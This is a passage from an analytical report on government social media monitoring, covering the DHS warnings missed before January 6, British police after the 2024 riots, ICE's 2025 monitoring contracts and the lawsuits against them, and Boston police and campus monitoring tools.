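2. At 10:27 am, the reviewer rejected it as hyperbole.
3. By 10:54 am, the collector had telephoned the department's lawyers, who considered it reportable.
4. At 12:16 am on January 6, the lawyers confirmed this by email.
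5. At 2:15 pm, rioters broke into the Capitol.
6. At 5:22 pm, a supervisor asked the oversight officer for the remaining clearance.

The inspector general found no sign that any supervisor had worked on the report in the roughly 17 hours between the lawyers' email and the request for clearance. Publishing it on time might still have changed little, because it didn't warn that a crowd would storm the Capitol. According to GAO, it described a possible member of the Proud Boys who was driving to Washington with enough ammunition to "win a small war", which was a good reason to look for this person.

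The office's other branches did no better. In December, field staff planned two reports, but their managers had stopped publishing on unclassified systems because of a major hack. On January 5, a field officer drafted a report on posts, viewed more than 1,800 times, about evading the police and choosing equipment to use against them. The officer emailed the draft to a colleague, and neither could later remember what happened to it.

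The counterterrorism analysts had a checklist of eight signs that a protest might turn violent, such as organisers calling on people to bring weapons. In September 2020 they published an assessment of Portland, Oregon, where they found five of the signs fully or partly present. They found seven for January 6, but presented the result only to the department's leaders, on the morning of the attack. A senior official said two days had not been enough time to publish it. A week later, the analysts produced and published a similar assessment of the presidential inauguration in three days.

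Staff did email warnings on five occasions before the attack, according to DHS OIG. On three of them, they passed on an FBI report about armed people waiting in Virginia. One of these emails went to the Capitol Police. When the inspector general later contacted people at the Capitol Police, the FBI and Washington's city police, they said they had received nothing from the office. An email to one recipient is easy to overlook and does not reach everyone who may need it.

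### Would a published warning have changed anything?

The office's staff disagree about this. The main reason for doubt is that the Capitol Police already had much of the information. Their January 3 assessment said that protesters might target Congress itself rather than counterprotesters, but their later assessments left this out. They sent the January 3 assessment only to sergeants and higher ranks, and their plans still assumed a manageable and largely peaceful protest.

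GAO surveyed Capitol Police officers and received 315 replies from a force of 1,782. Of the 190 who commented on information sharing, 159 said they had received too little intelligence or related guidance, or none. Officers with complaints may have been more likely to reply, but the force confirmed that it had no policy for sharing threat information across its ranks.

Parler sent one of the FBI's field offices 45 emails about terrorist threats between late November and January 20. The FBI could show that it had entered information from nine of these in its threat database, as its policy required. It did not tell auditors what had happened to the other 36.

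Monitoring did produce some useful leads, each of which gave officers a particular person to interview or a place to guard. After a tip about groups planning to surround the Capitol, the Capitol Police deployed a riot unit an hour earlier than planned. Secret Service agents met a man at the airport after a tip that he belonged to the Proud Boys, had bought a sniper rifle and was flying in to incite violence. The FBI looked into a social media user who had threatened a mass shooting in Washington and concluded that the user did not mean it.

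Hindsight also makes the missed warnings look clearer than they were. The inquiries collected posts that matched what later happened, but nobody has counted the similar posts that were not followed by violence. Facebook referred 73 possible cases of domestic terrorism to the FBI between October 1 and January 5. According to the FBI, only one concerned violence in Washington on January 6.

The analysts again found seven of their eight signs for the inauguration on January 20, but nobody attacked the ceremony. Thousands of soldiers were guarding it, so the warning may have been a false alarm or may have helped to prevent an attack. The checklist can justify extra guards, but commanders can't use it to predict which crowd will attack, because it gave January 6 and January 20 the same score.

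### Too many reports in Portland

A few months before the Capitol attack, the same office had been in trouble for reporting too much. During the Portland protests in the summer of 2020, it compiled intelligence on journalists and nonviolent protesters. CBS News reported that an internal review found poorly trained staff had helped collect it.

The official in charge of the collectors then checked 366 reports they had published between late May and early August. The office eventually withdrew 23 of them, or about 6%, for failing to meet its own rules. The rest were not necessarily useful, since a report can follow the rules without containing anything the police need to know.

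A separate review by the department's lawyers, dated January 6, 2021, was much more critical of the material's value. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute that campaigns against broad monitoring, quotes the review in *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring* (2024). The lawyers concluded that agents looking for emerging threats had gathered "information of limited value", which the center says included memes, hyperbole and political statements protected by the US Constitution. The center chose the quotations to support its case, but the criticism came from the department itself. The center also accepts that a specific and credible threat in a public post can justify an investigation.

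### How one office made both mistakes

After Portland, the office reported less but did not get better at choosing what to report. In the summer of 2020, its leaders had pushed collectors to report anything related to violence. Their successors wanted reports only when collectors were confident that a threat was real. One senior official later admitted that the change had gone too far. Of 24 members of the collection team, 22 told the inspector general that the criticism over Portland had affected their approach to January 6. Some described a "pendulum swing", and one said that people were afraid to do their jobs.

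The effect resembles raising a classifier's threshold, which reduces false alarms but does not make the classifier better at recognising real threats. To recognise threats better, the collectors needed training, clear examples and feedback on which reports had proved useful, and they had little of any of these.

The higher threshold applied to reporting but not to collection. In the week before January 6, collectors were still searching for strangers' posts and copying them into a government document. The people who wrote those posts lost some privacy, but the police got no published warning. An office can therefore collect too much while issuing too few warnings, which is the worst combination for a proportionality test.

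Concern for civil liberties seems to explain only part of the failure. Collectors feared criticism, and election reports needed extra clearances. But the lawyers approved the only report they received within two hours, and the delay came afterwards, when supervisors did not act on it. The existing rules also allowed collectors to report threats they considered unlikely. The inspector general recommended better training, quicker reviews and a backup way to publish, but not looser rules on what to collect. The office went further in February 2021, when it let the collection team release reports again without outside clearance.

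In a second audit, published in July 2022, DHS OIG (2022) concluded that weaknesses in the office's open-source reporting still made it harder for the office to inform decision-makers about threats. The office had begun to rewrite its policies, revise its training and upgrade its technology.

### How British police turned posts into "threats"

*Managing 'Threats'* (Dencik, Hintz and colleagues, 2015) describes how British police were using social media almost a decade before the 2024 riots. The Cardiff University researchers interviewed officers who dealt with protest and what the police called domestic extremism, and analysed tweets about several protests to imitate police methods.

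Most of the software came from commercial suppliers and often had its origins in marketing. A company might use such a program to find out who is talking about its trainers, how they feel about them and whose opinion others follow. Police asked much the same questions about a march:

- Did posts contain "threat words" such as "guns", "flares" or "knife"?
- How many people would come, and who were they?
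- Which accounts were influential, and who was organising the event?
- Less often, what was the mood of the crowd, and where was it gathering?

The results could be misleading. Searching for threat words produces false matches, as any keyword search does. Officers also did not always distinguish clearly between influencers and organisers, even though someone whose post about a march spreads widely may have had no part in planning it. Police did not help design the algorithms, which makes it harder for them to explain why the software picked out a particular person.

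Officers combined the software's results with informants' reports and existing databases, and they stressed the role of professional judgment. Dencik and colleagues argued that an experienced officer can correct an obviously wrong match, but can also bring in old prejudices and present the result as neutral data. The researchers also warned that police might treat any uncertainty in a prediction as a risk and intervene more than necessary.

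Police used social media to help decide whether to arrest people before an event, approach particular individuals or groups, or change tactics on the day. "Domestic extremism" had originally referred to radical animal rights activists, but the police had extended it to other causes without a clear definition. Unlike the American collectors, who had three grounds for reporting, officers had no fixed criteria for distinguishing dissent from danger.

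Police understood the surveillance law of the time to restrict repeated visits to a person's profile and how long they could keep the data. Many officers considered using public posts fairer and more proportionate than other kinds of intelligence gathering. This is probably true compared with sending an undercover officer into a protest group, but a search of public posts can take in far more people than an undercover officer could meet.

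### The riots of 2024

These methods suit marches announced in advance, but police had much less time before the 2024 riots. On July 29, an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, and false claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online within hours. A crowd attacked police near the town's mosque the next evening, and rioting soon followed in other places.

The police inspectorate for England and Wales published two reports on the police response to the 2024 riots. In the first, in December 2024, it concluded that intelligence assessments had not correctly predicted the rise in violent disorder and that police had underestimated the risk despite earlier outbreaks. In the second, in May 2025, it found that police handling of online content had not kept pace with the speed of online communication. It also wanted forces to do more to counter false stories.

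The inspectorate found no conclusive evidence that any particular group had planned and coordinated the riots. This limits what monitoring could have achieved, because there may have been no organiser to identify or plan to intercept. Police would have had to notice a rumour spreading, judge that people would act on it and guess where. A map of influential accounts can help police notice the rumour, but it helps much less in judging whether and where people will act on it.

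As part of the government's response, police planned to set up a National Internet Intelligence Investigations team within the centre that coordinates large police operations across forces. The plan became public in July 2025. The policing minister said the team would monitor social media intelligence and advise local forces on how to use it. Opposition politicians objected that it would police people's opinions.

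A national team could at least reduce duplication. It could also help small forces, which may not have an analyst on duty when a rumour about Southport leads to a riot hundreds of miles away. But a central team also adds another handover, and the American inquiries show how easily a warning can be lost when it is passed on. It is unclear whether the British team has given forces earlier or more accurate warnings. To find out, an evaluator would need the team's dated warnings, including those that were not followed by disorder, and a record of what local commanders did with them.

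### Would better AI have prevented these failures?

The best argument for AI is based on the collectors' working conditions. The Office of Intelligence and Analysis had a small, inexperienced staff who searched by hand. On January 4, one collector thought some posts were reportable but did not write them up because her shift was ending. A present-day language model could have drafted the report in seconds, saved posts before users deleted them, and followed up a December 21 tip that a staff member later said had "slipped away".

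A model could also have applied the rules more consistently. The collectors usually stopped when they decided that a post was hyperbole, but software can check every post against all three grounds. Its checks are not affected by fear of a reprimand or by the assumption that a colleague on the next shift will handle a post.

The strongest argument for AI monitoring here is that it might have detected patterns across posts. Collectors tended to judge posts one at a time, and almost any single post about storming Congress could be bluster. A map of the entrances, similar statements from a dozen people and repeated advice on bringing weapons are stronger evidence when considered together. Software that counted such posts each day and compared the totals with those from the weeks before earlier marches might have shown that January 6 was different. False alarms, which make mass searches for individual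 attackers unworkable, are also less of a problem for this kind of warning, because the police need only decide how well to guard one building on one day. They could do that without compiling a list of names.

Other agencies already had monitoring software, but it did not prevent the attack. GAO found that five of the ten agencies used tools to search several platforms at once, and that three of those five obtained information about possible violence at the Capitol. On January 5, the day before the attack, a monitoring service sent a post about killing federal officers and storming the building to the office that maintains the Capitol. The office's security chief forwarded it to the Capitol Police command centre that day.

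Those tools were primitive by today's standards. The Brennan Center found that popular products often relied on keywords. It thought language models might do better, or at least be marketed as an improvement. It also warned that AI would fill social networks with more convincing fakes. In a fast-moving crisis like the one after Southport, a model that fluently summarises a false rumour could make matters worse.

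Better software would also have repeated some of the office's mistakes. A classifier trained on the collectors' past decisions would have learned to treat talk of storming the Capitol as hyperbole. A language model told to report only threats that were certainly real would probably have reported very little. No model could have made a supervisor open the lawyers' email or Capitol Police commanders change their plans, unless someone had authorized it to send warnings directly. Such authority would have removed the human check on false alarms, which the Portland reports suggest the office badly needed.

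AI might therefore have produced an earlier and clearer warning about January 6, but the evidence does not support the claim that it would have prevented the attack. The case for AI is weaker for the 2024 riots, because there was less time and there may have been no plan to find.

Researchers could test part of the argument by giving a model saved posts from before January 6, the inauguration and several peaceful marches, and asking it to rate the danger of each event. The posts would be hard to assemble because some of the staff who searched by hand have left and their agencies did not keep their records. Researchers would also need a model whose training data did not cover the Capitol attack.

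## Social media monitoring by United States immigration authorities

The US Department of Homeland Security, whose intelligence office published no warning before the Capitol attack, also runs the country's main immigration agencies. In 2015, these agencies began testing social media checks on applicants for refugee status or visas. In 2025, one of the agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), asked contractors to search everybody's public posts for threats to its staff and to count negative comments about the agency.

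### Three pilots without a definition of success

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The wife had entered the country on a fiancée visa the year before. Within two weeks, 25 senators asked the department to check visa applicants' social media for connections to terrorism. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said the same month that the couple had expressed their support for jihad in private messages, which a search of their public posts would have missed.

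The department started three pilots. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications to stay in the country, ran two of them and ICE ran the third. DHS OIG's *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017), a review by the department's inspector general, describes their design:

| Start | People checked | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | USCIS applicants, including refugees | An automated search tool and manual checks | Officers found little activity on the platforms that the tool could reach |
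| April 2016 | More USCIS applicants, who could choose whether to give their user names | A tool from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and manual checks | Officers found manual searches better at identifying accounts |
| August 2016 | Applicants for temporary visas | A different search tool, which ICE also wanted to use for monitoring after the application | Still under way during the review |

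The public version of the review redacts how many people each pilot checked and how many accounts officers found. Even with the full numbers, readers could not tell whether the pilots worked, because nobody had defined success beforehand.

In the first pilot, officers sorted applicants by whether they had a confirmed, likely or unconfirmed account, or none. These categories measure how often officers found accounts, but not whether the accounts helped them decide applications. In the second, USCIS rejected the DARPA tool because the accounts it found did not always match the applicants, but the agency had never set a level of accuracy for the tool to reach. ICE had chosen some measures for its pilot but had no plan for using the results to evaluate it. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the tests also did not track whether officers had linked accounts to the right people, or whether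 any posts were grounds for refusing entry.

A better trial would have had two groups of officers decide the same applications, one with the social media results and one without. The department could then have counted the decisions that differed and checked which were right. The inspector general recommended clear objectives and standards. The department agreed and pointed out that neither the government nor any company could screen social media on a large scale when the pilots began.

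### Did collecting account names improve vetting?

In a late 2016 briefing, USCIS told the incoming Trump administration that it had found no clear links to national security concerns in refugees' social media accounts, even for applicants whom other checks had flagged as possible threats. This was the closest the pilots came to measuring recall, and the result was poor, although the other checks may have flagged some harmless people.

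According to the Brennan Center, the White House budget office approved a State Department plan in April 2019 to expand the collection of social media account names to about 15 million travellers a year. Two years later, the budget office rejected a similar request from Homeland Security because the department had not adequately shown that the information would be of practical use. In October 2023, The New York Times reported on internal documents obtained by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which intelligence officials judged that the account names had added little or nothing to the screening of visa applicants for terrorism.

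The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting* offers a likely explanation. Terrorists can leave accounts off the form, and officers must spend a long time reading what honest applicants submit. If officers don't trust the lists, they have to find the accounts themselves, which proved difficult in the pilot programmes. If they linked 1% of 15 million travellers a year to the wrong account, they would misjudge 150,000 people.

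A current language model could read applicants' posts far faster and in more languages than the officers of 2016 could, but only if someone had first found the accounts. The requirement may still have some value that the assessments did not measure, since lying on a visa form can itself be a ground for refusing the visa.

### What ICE bought and what it only planned

During 2025, ICE paid for three monitoring services and drafted a plan for a fourth:

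| Project | Cost | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat monitoring by the contractor Amivero | Up to $8.2 million over three years | Finding threats to ICE | In operation |
| Zignal Labs software | $5.7 million | Analysing social media in real time | Bought |
| Tangles and Webloc | $2 million | Watching accounts and tracking phones | Bought |
| Round-the-clock team | No published total | Locating people for arrest | Planned in October 2025 |

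The three purchases are small compared with the department's total spending on surveillance technology. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a database of changes in immigration policy, cites an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the department spent a record $425 million on this technology the previous year.

Zignal Labs sells software that uses machine learning to analyse public posts. The Lever, an investigative news site, reported the contract in October 2025 and said the company advertises that it can process more than 8 billion posts a day.

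Tangles and Webloc both come from the company Penlink. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which summarises a report by the technology site 404 Media, an ICE agent can use Tangles to put accounts on a watch list, look for faces in pictures and analyse the sentiment of a person's posts. With Webloc, the agent can find which phones were in a given area at a given time and where else those phones went, so even someone who never posts anything can appear in ICE's searches. The agent needs no warrant for either tool.

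The planned round-the-clock team would locate people whom ICE wants to arrest, rather than monitor threats. Its analysts would start with a person's name and look for an address, a car or a workplace. They could also search for the person's relatives, friends and colleagues if this might reveal where the person was. ICE's draft *Performance Work Statement* (2025) asks for at least 28 contractors, 12 in Vermont and 16 in California, with the California office open day and night.

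Under the draft, analysts would have 30 minutes to develop an urgent lead, such as one on a suspected terrorist, and eight hours for a lead on someone with no convictions but a significant arrest record. At least 75% of cases would have to meet their deadlines. Each analyst would also have to produce a referral in at least 35% of assigned cases, and a finding that the person is dead, in prison or abroad would count as a referral. Government staff would review leads for accuracy, but the draft sets no maximum error rate. These targets give analysts a reason to accept doubtful matches between accounts and people.

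ICE justifies the team by saying that earlier searches without social media "have had limited success" because the people it looks for deliberately make themselves hard to find. This is plausible, but the draft does not compare success rates with and without social media. It also lists Google+, which closed to the public in 2019, among the sites to search. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the plan was still a request for information in October 2025, the stage at which an agency asks companies what they could offer. The draft therefore shows what ICE wanted, but not whether the team ever started work.

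### The request to count criticism

ICE did put its threat monitoring into operation. In February 2025, The Intercept reported that ICE was asking companies to help monitor threats online, and that the search might also pick up people who merely criticised the agency. ICE asked for protection at three levels: at least 12 senior leaders, the general workforce and its buildings, and particular employees or operations as needed.

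The request covers far more than threatening messages. The contractor was to monitor "all social media activities" in real time, including on the dark web, and to do the following:

- classify sentiment as positive, neutral or negative
- report the total number of negative references to ICE
- connect a person's accounts on different platforms and draw up a psychological profile
- work out a person's location more precisely than an ordinary location tag allows
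- recover deleted messages
- use facial recognition to identify people who make threats

For each person identified as a threat, the contractor would supply a home address, date of birth, Social Security number, vehicle registration, employer and criminal record where available. If this information was incomplete, ICE would accept partial details, including possible relatives and associates. If the contractor linked an account to the wrong person, that person's family could end up in the file.

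ICE limited contractors to openly accessible sources and barred them from contacting the people they watched or posing online as a real person. But it also wanted to know which websites someone had visited before making a threat, and it is hard to see how a contractor could learn this from public posts.

The request lists the number of negative references separately from threats to leaders, employees and facilities, so ICE was not simply using "negative" to mean "threatening". ICE could have a harmless reason to collect both figures. Dividing the number of threats by the number of critical posts would give a rough base rate, and an analyst could do this without recording anybody's name. The danger is that the same contractor has the tools and instructions to identify people, so it could easily go from counting critical posts to listing the people who wrote them.

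Amivero, a Virginia company, won the contract on September 22, 2025, after sixteen companies bid. HigherGov's *47QRCA25DS654-70CMSD25FR0000140* (2025), a record based on federal contract data, lists a maximum value of $8,186,089, of which ICE had committed $3.4 million by October.

On December 1, 2026, the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of the programme based on public documents. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises the findings. ICE had approved continuous monitoring of public posts in a privacy assessment in August 2025, and had given the work to two of its units, Homeland Security Investigations and the Office of Professional Responsibility. The latter usually investigates misconduct by ICE's own staff.

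YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that ICE states in the assessment that all the tools these units use search using "threat-based keywords". Such a filter would narrow the search but still flag many harmless posts. ICE does not directly notify people when it captures their posts. The assessment gives only two ways to avoid collection: not posting, or limiting who can see the posts.

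ICE may also keep the data it collects. A 2025 notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, added location data and records from the use of social media tools to the categories of information in one of ICE's record systems.

### The evidence of danger to officers

ICE justifies its monitoring by saying that online threats have grown and have led to attacks on its buildings and its employees' homes. Some of the danger is undisputed. In September 2025, a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees.

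According to YAC News, the department has also cited a 1,300% increase in assaults on officers, a 3,200% increase in attacks with vehicles and an 8,000% increase in death threats since President Trump returned to office in January 2025. The department refused to give the annual numbers when reporters asked, so the increase in death threats could be from one to 81 or from 100 to 8,100.

Even with the numbers, the comparison would be hard to interpret. ICE made far more arrests in this period, so its officers had more confrontations in which they could be assaulted. An agency that pays people to look for death threats will also find some it would have missed before. To show that danger had risen, the department would have to count the same kinds of threats in the same way in both periods and measure assaults per operation.

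None of the percentages measures what the monitoring achieved. To measure that, ICE would need to show how many credible threats its contractors found first, how many people it investigated because of them, and how many of those people it cleared.

### What happened to people whom ICE noticed

Most known cases come from journalists and from lawyers for people whom ICE investigated, so they may overrepresent weak cases. An investigation that uncovers a real plot may also stay secret for months.

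In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, while she was working at a polling station. According to Maxwell, they gave her a written warning about a post that identified Jonathan Ross, the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. They asked her to delete the post and sign the notice, and she refused. The department later alleged that she had published Ross's home address, which she denies. Prosecutors have reportedly not charged her, and she has requested the records behind the warning.

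The dispute over whether the post included the officer's home address matters because publishing an address could help an attacker find the officer, while naming an officer involved in a fatal shooting is ordinary public discussion. ICE's contractors take screenshots, so if the post included an address, ICE should be able to produce a copy.

The government has also used subpoenas to make platforms reveal who runs anonymous accounts, in hundreds of cases, according to the Monitor. Reddit objected to one demand, arguing that its users were exercising their right to free speech. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that the government had begun using grand jury subpoenas, which prosecutors use in criminal investigations, but that nobody had been charged in these cases.

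The absence of charges leaves the public without the simplest evidence that the system finds criminals. It doesn't prove that every alert was false, because officers may warn someone, decide that the danger has passed and close the file. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated over their posts, told the Journal that the cases she had seen involved rude remarks and nothing close to a true threat. The department denies that it is trying to suppress speech and says the subpoenas came from investigations into threats and the publication of officers' personal details.

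### Public posts and the Constitution

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects criticism of the government, including insults and exaggeration, but not true threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that to punish someone for a threat, the state must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Officers can rarely establish this from the words alone.

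The government's best argument is that officers may read anything the public can read. Courts have generally not treated looking at a public post as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. Police would struggle to prevent attacks if they had to ignore public threats until someone reported them.

Opponents reply that the government's purpose matters even when the material is public. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Set Up A Social Media Dragnet* (2025) argues that tallying negative comments is not a legitimate use of government power. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of Homeland Security, told the Monitor that threats to officers could not justify collecting personal information wholesale. The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing people for protected opinions, and a file on critics makes such punishment easier to carry out and harder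 to detect.

People who challenge monitoring in court must first show that it has harmed them or specifically threatens to. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over an Army programme that collected information about protests, much of it from news reports and public meetings. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the plaintiffs complained only that the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking, and had not shown a specific present harm or a specific threat of future harm. A visit from agents, a subpoena or a cancelled visa is therefore much stronger ground for a lawsuit than a general fear of being watched.

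Noncitizens face a further difficulty because the government can argue that it has more freedom in deciding who may stay in the country than in deciding whom to imprison. It can cite *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to deport former members of the Communist Party. However, the Court had said in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) that freedom of speech extends to foreigners living in the country.

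In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police need a warrant to ask technology companies for location data on all the phones in an area. But the ruling does not stop agencies from buying similar data from brokers, as the American Immigration Council pointed out in an analysis summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. ICE can therefore still use Webloc to get much the same information without a warrant.

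### The unions' lawsuit

In October 2025, three labour unions sued the Departments of State and Homeland Security in a federal court in New York. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions, sets out their case in *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025). EFF alleges that the departments use AI and other automated tools to monitor the lawful speech of noncitizens who are legally in the country.

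The suit concerns visas and deportation, not ICE's contract for protecting its staff. According to the complaint, the monitoring grew out of "Catch and Revoke", a State Department initiative of March 2025 to cancel the visas of students it accused of supporting Hamas. A group of Homeland Security analysts known as the "Tiger Team" compiled records on people who had expressed disfavoured views, and the programme then spread to visa applicants. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises these claims and the unions' requests that the court declare the programme unlawful, stop it, prevent the government from relying on the records, and cancel the decisions that put the programme into effect.

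The unions mainly object that the programme selects people by viewpoint. Unlike a rule against threats, a search for one side's opinions does not apply equally to supporters and opponents of a cause. The unions also say that the monitoring has made it harder for them to communicate with members and recruit new ones. This may help them avoid the outcome of *Laird*, because a union that loses contact with its members has suffered more than private unease.

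On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the government's request to dismiss the suit, as EFF (2026) reported. The case can proceed, but the judge has not found that the programme is unlawful. At this stage, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a lawsuit. The unions still have to prove how the software works, whom it selects and what officials do with the results.

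### Measuring self-censorship

The unions surveyed their members for the case. More than half of the United Auto Workers respondents who knew about the monitoring said they had changed what they did on social media. This is useful evidence that some people reacted, but a weak basis for estimating how many, because frightened members may have been more likely to answer and respondents may have known that their answers would support a lawsuit. People also remember their reasons imperfectly.

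Fear of monitoring is also difficult to separate from fear of arrest. In March 2025, immigration agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student who had co-written an opinion article criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. A foreign student who deleted posts that spring may have been reacting to the arrest rather than to news about monitoring software. Researchers studying the effect of monitoring alone have to distinguish the two fears, although the student may not be able to.

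A survey of a random sample avoids some of these problems. In late 2014 and early 2015, the Pew Research Center asked American adults how they had responded to Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, which began in June 2013. Of those who had heard of the surveillance programmes, 34% had taken at least one step to hide information from the government, 15% used social media less often, and 13% had avoided certain terms online. These respondents were not trying to win a lawsuit, but they were still reporting their own behaviour and explaining it afterwards.

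In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, between January 2012 and August 2014. The subjects came from a list of keywords that Homeland Security had used to monitor social media. After June 2013, average views fell by about 20%, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

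The sudden change at a known date and the comparison articles make it more likely that the disclosures caused the fall, but something else may also have reduced interest in terrorism that summer. Page counts don't identify readers, so the study can't show who stayed away or why. It also measured reading about terrorism, while ICE's critics worry about people who stop speaking about immigration policy.

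An experiment can establish cause more firmly by choosing at random who is reminded of surveillance. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State. Beforehand, a randomly chosen group saw a message that the government might monitor their online activity. In that group, people who thought their opinion was unpopular were generally less willing to express it. But none of the participants risked losing a visa, and they only said what they would do about an invented post, a few minutes after the reminder.

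The Wikipedia study and the experiment make it credible that monitoring discourages lawful reading and speech. We can't use either to estimate how large this effect is for ICE monitoring, because ICE's targets face more serious consequences than most Wikipedia readers did in 2013. A closer test would compare how consenting citizens and noncitizens in the same unions posted before and after the programme became public. It could still underestimate the effect, because the people most afraid of monitoring would probably refuse to take part.

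## Monitoring software bought by American city, county and campus police

ICE has published almost nothing about what its monitoring finds. Outsiders know more about monitoring by local police, because campaigners and journalists have used state public-records laws to obtain thousands of pages of alerts, contracts and emails. The records cover three products: Geofeedia, which searched posts by keyword and place; Social Sentinel, which used AI to flag students' posts; and Overwatch, which runs fake personas that talk to suspects online.

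### Boston's search terms

Geofeedia showed police what people were posting in a chosen area and emailed them whenever a new post contained a chosen word. The Boston Regional Intelligence Center, a police unit that shares intelligence with other agencies, tried it for two weeks in January 2014 and two more that November, then subscribed from January 2015 to May 2016. The subscription cost $26,698, according to Eledroos and Crockford (2018), who analysed the records for the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

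The police released about 1,900 email alerts. These are some of the terms they searched for:

| Search terms | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| protest, Ferguson, #blacklivesmatter | News and activism about police violence |
| #muslimlivesmatter | Solidarity after the killing of three Muslim students in North Carolina |
| ummah | Arabic for "community" |
| al Sham | Arabic for, roughly, Greater Syria |
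| jannah, tawheed, shirk | Islamic terms for paradise, the oneness of God and idolatry |
| ISIS | The terrorist organisation, and news or jokes about it |
| bikelife | Riding dirt bikes in the city |

About 67% of the alerts came from a category that the police had named "Islamic Extremist Terminology". Someone who invited Muslims to a charity walk against hunger triggered an alert by using the word "ummah". The software also flagged tweets from Boston about an attack on a synagogue in Copenhagen because they contained the hashtag #muslimlivesmatter.

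The software also picked up political speech. During the November 2014 trial, it collected a Facebook post by a city councillor, Tito Jackson, about homelessness, health care and police brutality. In March 2016, after encouragement from Geofeedia, an analyst used it to look at posts by pupils who had walked out of school over budget cuts.

Eledroos and Crockford found no posts that appeared to link the people who wrote them to terrorism or other violence. The posts that mentioned ISIS were jokes or comments on the news. If even 1% of the alerts had been real threats, there would have been about 19. The records don't show whether police investigated anyone who wrote the posts, so a useful lead could have left no trace in the emails. Eledroos and Crockford mention only one possible result, the arrest of 14 people for reckless driving in May 2016. Searches for dirt-bike riders may have helped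 police make those arrests.

Boston police called the ACLU's conclusions misguided. They said the software had helped them monitor events that could draw crowds and threaten security, and that they had not targeted speech or political affiliation (Daily Sabah, 2018). Monitoring events doesn't explain why most of the alerts concerned a list of Islamic words, though commanders may well have found it useful to know about a coming march.

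Police in Huntington Beach, California, used Geofeedia for a narrower purpose during a surfing contest in 2015. They watched for words such as "gun", "fight" and "shoot" in posts from around parking garages where teenagers gathered, and sent patrol officers to check. *Mining Social Media Data for Policing, the Ethical Way*, an article from Harvard's Data-Smart City Solutions, calls this relatively successful but doesn't say what the officers found. A false match did little harm, because an officer only had to walk past a garage and didn't need to know who had written the post.

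### Boston's missing rules

Boston police no longer use Geofeedia, but the intelligence centre still monitors social media. In May 2026, the Brennan Center (2026) published the results of an inquiry it had begun with a records request in January 2020. The Brennan Center released more than 1,000 pages of police documents, along with the department's written answers and information from a police lawyer.

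The centre's analysts now use commercial software such as Chorus Intelligence Suite, as well as accounts under false names. They can search broadly for demonstrations and other public events with some connection to Boston, and may look more regularly at the accounts of anyone who promotes one. The inquiry found several gaps in the rules:

- No policy specifically covers the targeting of individuals on social media.
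- Analysts do not have to document their continuing use of a false account.
- The centre keeps no central audit trail of its activities.

The department's lawyer said analysts use false accounts mainly to watch without engaging, although they may also send friend requests and messages without revealing that they work for the police. The department began drafting social media policies in February 2022 and had not finished them by May 2026. The Brennan Center learned of the missing logs from the department.

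The released documents contain little evidence of useful warnings. The centre began its reports on threats to the November 2024 election by stating that it knew of no specific, credible threat. It then passed on items such as a report from Tennessee about someone who had tried to fly an armed drone into an energy facility. The drone incident was serious but had little to do with voting in Boston.

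A separate police unit, the Youth Violence Strike Force, searches for information about gangs and gun violence, which is more targeted than searching a city for Arabic words. But officers are also told to monitor gang members' relatives and "associates", whom nobody suspects of a crime. Officers have added people to the department's gang database only because of their clothes, such as Chicago Bulls apparel, so a wrong entry can lead police to monitor a whole family.

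### Social Sentinel's alerts

Social Sentinel's makers promised colleges early warning of students who might harm themselves or others. *Tracked* (2022), a Dallas Morning News investigation with journalists at Berkeley, identified at least 37 colleges that had used the service since 2015. The company's co-founder, a former campus police chief, had claimed that hundreds of colleges used it. Three of the contracts cost between $12,750 and $24,500 a year.

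The reporters obtained more than 56,000 pages of documents and analysed nearly 4,200 flagged posts. Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023) reports that thousands of the posts were innocuous and that the reporters found no evidence that an alert had saved a student's life. A dozen school officials raised concerns about the service, and some put its "false positive rate" at close to 99%. They seem to have meant that 99 of every 100 alerts were wrong, a precision of about 1%. This figure is an estimate by users of the system, not a count of serious alerts.

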